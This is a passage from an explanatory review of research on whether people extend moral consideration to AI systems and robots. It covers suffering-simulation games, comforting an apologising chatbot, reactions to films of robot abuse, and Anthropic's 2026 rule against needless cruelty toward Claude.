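| The AI's reaction is hidden | stay | fall | stay | stay |
| Participants may avoid knowing which option harms | stay | stay | fall | stay |
| The researcher can't see individual choices | stay | stay | stay | fall |

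In the recording condition, participants would read or hear the same expressions of suffering but know that someone had prepared them in advance and that no AI was involved. If they refused as often as before, concern for the AI could hardly be the main reason. In the hidden condition, GPT-4o would still simulate suffering, but nobody would have to witness it.

The third change needs a slightly more complicated game, in which a coin flip decides whether the better-paid option causes suffering and participants can look at the result for free before they choose. Participants who care about the AI have good reason to look, but those who mainly want to feel kind can take the money without looking and tell themselves that their choice probably caused no suffering.

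For the last change, the researcher could tell participants that a computer will replace a third of the choices with coin flips before recording them. The researcher could still work out the overall rate of harm but would never know what a particular person had chosen.

If only one addition were possible, the recording would be the best choice because it directly tests whether an AI's presence matters. Without it, discomfort at the display seems to explain people's behaviour at least as well as moral consideration does, especially for people who doubt that the AI can feel anything.

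Varying the bonus would make the game a better measure of individuals. Two people who always refuse 10 cents get the same score, though one might accept 50 cents and the other refuse $20. Recording the largest bonus each person refuses would distinguish them, and would also show how much of the restraint depends on the bonus being small.

### Helping a chatbot that makes mistakes

People can also treat an AI well when nothing tempts them to treat it badly. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 244 people each label 20 pictures with a chatbot, deciding, for example, whether a picture showed a cat or an owl. A picture counted as a success only if both partners chose the right label. The chatbot was right about the first 12 pictures and wrong about the last 8. It then apologised, explained its mistakes and promised to do better,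 which gave participants a chance to comfort it.

Each chatbot had either a human-like identity or a plainly artificial one, expressed a lot of emotion or little, and did or didn't use non-verbal expressions such as emoticons. All three human-like features made participants offer more emotional support during the conversation. The human-like identity and greater emotional expression also increased participants' intention to give practical help. These two features raised empathy for the chatbot, which statistically accounted for at least part of their effect on helping.

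This study has much better correspondence than a general survey because the researchers measured empathy for the same chatbot that participants could comfort, and measured both empathy and support in one session. That probably helps explain why the two were related, but it also means the result provides little evidence about whether a general attitude would predict support. The researchers varied the chatbot rather than empathy itself, so some other reaction to its human-like features could have increased both empathy and support.

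Participants attributed their behaviour to empathy for the chatbot's situation and to its seeming human. Empathy is not the same as moral consideration, and the second explanation sounds more like ordinary manners than a moral judgment. Kind words also take almost no effort. Most people say that it's all right when someone apologises, and many will do so out of habit when the apology comes from a machine.

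Practical help is even harder to interpret, because it often benefits someone other than the robot or chatbot. Li and colleagues cite studies in which people guided delivery robots along the right route or gave money to robots and chatbots that were collecting for groups such as refugees. A person who redirects a lost delivery robot may be thinking of whoever is waiting for the parcel, and someone who donates through a chatbot is presumably trying to help refugees. A user who corrects a chatbot's mistakes gets better service. The help may still be sincere, but there is no particular reason to expect a scale of moral consideration to predict it.

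Researchers could avoid this problem by offering participants a way to help that benefits only the AI, if they could make the benefit believable. For example, participants could choose to spend two extra minutes on a dull task so that a chatbot could stop processing abusive messages. If a second group had the same choice for a spam filter, comparing the groups would remove much of the effect of general helpfulness.

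### Watching people mistreat robots

In both of these studies, the participants themselves treat the AI well or badly. Other studies show people films of someone else mistreating a robot and record their reactions. These allow a comparison between the feelings viewers report and their facial expressions, but they don't measure behaviour towards a robot, since the viewers can't intervene.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, randomly assigned 201 people to watch one of three films, each about 35 seconds long. In one, a person broke the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In another, people kept knocking over a two-legged robot by kicking and pushing it. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid robot. Software counted viewers' brief expressions of anger through their webcams, and viewers then rated their own emotions and the robot.

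| Average | Spider | Two-legged | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived humanness | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Reported anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Reported guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions per viewer | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Self-reports and facial expressions gave different results for the humanoid. Its viewers reported about as much anger on its behalf as viewers of the two-legged robot did, and roughly 0.6 standard deviations more than viewers of the spider. But their faces showed hardly more anger than the faces of people who watched the spider.

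Yang and colleagues connect the facial result with the uncanny valley, the idea that people find almost-human things unsettling. Viewers rated the two-legged robot as the eeriest, and the researchers conclude that eeriness increased the urge to protect it. The evidence for this is thin. The two-legged robot and the humanoid did not differ significantly in eeriness, though they did in how far they sent shivers down viewers' spines. They also did not differ reliably in perceived humanness, so it is unclear which was closer to the uncanny valley.

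The facial result also seems to depend on very few people. An average of 0.16 expressions across 201 viewers is about 32 expressions in total. The standard deviation was 0.891, more than five times the average, so a small group produced most of them. If the software recorded whole-number counts, at least one viewer must have shown five or more angry expressions, and no more than about two dozen can have shown any. The webcam therefore detected no anger in around 180 viewers, although many of them reported feeling some. A few unusually expressive viewers in the two-legged group could have produced the whole effect.

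The disagreement between the software and the self-reports isn't good evidence that people exaggerated their anger about the humanoid, because people who watch a film alone can be angry without scowling, and the software may miss a lot. But self-reports can overstate anger, since someone who has just watched a group bully a humanoid and is then asked about anger can easily infer what a decent person would answer.

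Brain imaging avoids some of the problems with faces. Yang and colleagues cite research in which watching a robot being abused produced a similar but weaker pattern of brain activity to watching violence against a person. But a bodily reaction can't show what the viewer thinks the robot is owed.

The films also differed in how people treated the robots. Breaking off a spider robot's legs one at a time can look like a durability test, and one viewer called it excellent training in functioning despite damage, whereas taunting a humanoid is hard to see as anything but bullying. To find out whether the robot's shape matters, researchers would have to show viewers different robots being treated in the same way.

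Viewers' written answers are more revealing than their ratings or facial expressions. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* analyses their answers to six open questions. The number of viewers, their average age and their average anger all match the 2025 paper, so this is almost certainly a second analysis of the same data rather than a replication. One viewer of the spider film wrote: "It is morally acceptable, I still felt hurt seeing it, which I can't explain." This person would seem to care about the robot on a scale that measures distress but not on one that measures moral judgment.

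Many viewers of the other two films condemned the treatment they saw because of what it showed about the people doing it. One asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Others worried that cruelty to humanoids would spread to animals and people, or objected to damaging expensive property. An item about whether the treatment was wrong would count all these viewers as concerned for the robot.

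*Whether We Care, How We Reason* also tested whether a general moral questionnaire predicted people's reactions. It divided viewers at the median by how much more weight they gave to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity. The half above the median was more willing to be physically near the robot (5.97 compared with 5.46), but the study reports no such difference in anger. The correspondence principle would predict a weak relation between a broad moral outlook and a reaction to one film, though splitting people into two halves also discards information and makes any relation harder to detect.

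The two halves did differ in their reasons. Among viewers of the two-legged robot and the humanoid, those who gave relatively more weight to loyalty, authority and purity tended to judge the bullies' character, and about 40% of them supported some legal protection for robots. The other half also condemned the bullies, but often supported legal protection only if robots changed in some way, such as becoming sentient. On a single item about support for protection, someone who wants it now for the sake of public decency could score the same as someone who wants it later for the sake of the robots.

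### A rule against cruelty to a chatbot

Since late 2026, people have had a real policy to agree or disagree with. In October, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new rules for users of its AI models, including Claude, effective 12 November. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the rules ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards the models. The ban covers only extreme cases, in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction and testing of the models are still allowed.

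The main penalty for abusing Claude is mild. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reports that Claude can end an abusive conversation and that the rule doesn't explicitly mention bans. However, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) gives the company a general power to suspend or terminate the access of users who break its rules.

No test of any moral consideration scale against people's views on this rule, or on a comparable real decision, has come to light.

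Such a test would cost little to run, and the rule suits it well because the rule concerns a named system and a fairly specific kind of act. Researchers could give people one of the general scales, then describe the rule a few weeks later and ask whether they support it. They should also include a closely matched item, such as whether it is wrong to be cruel to Claude for no reason. The matched item would almost certainly predict support better than the general score, so researchers should test whether the general score predicts anything beyond it.

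The choice of scale would matter a great deal. The rule forbids needless cruelty but does not give Claude equality, freedom or a vote. Someone who sees AI as similar to a working horse could fully support the rule and still score low on the PMP or the Robot Rights and Responsibilities Scale. The item about protecting AI from cruelty in the survey by Lima and colleagues matches the rule much more closely. If the PMP failed to predict support for the rule, the most likely explanation would be that its items cover other things.

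Support would also depend on things other than moral consideration. Some people would favour the rule because they think cruelty is bad for the cruel person. Others may care about Claude but oppose the rule because they don't want a company to judge the tone of private conversations. Researchers would therefore need to measure trust in Anthropic and general attitudes to rules about speech. A scale would be of little use for this purpose if it predicted support no better than trust in Anthropic did.

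Records of what users do would be stronger evidence than opinions about the rule, but extreme cruelty is probably rare, and rare acts are hard to predict. Suppose 1% of users broke the rule and scored one standard deviation lower on moral consideration than everyone else. Even with this large difference, the correlation between the score and breaking the rule would be only about −.10. Researchers should compare the two groups' average scores as well as reporting the correlation, or they may overlook a real difference.

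Milder behaviour, such as insults, is presumably much more common, but it is also more ambiguous. A user who types abuse for an hour may be writing a villain's dialogue, testing how the model responds under pressure, or losing patience with a spreadsheet. The rule exempts all three, but a count of abusive messages would group these users with those who wanted to hurt Claude.
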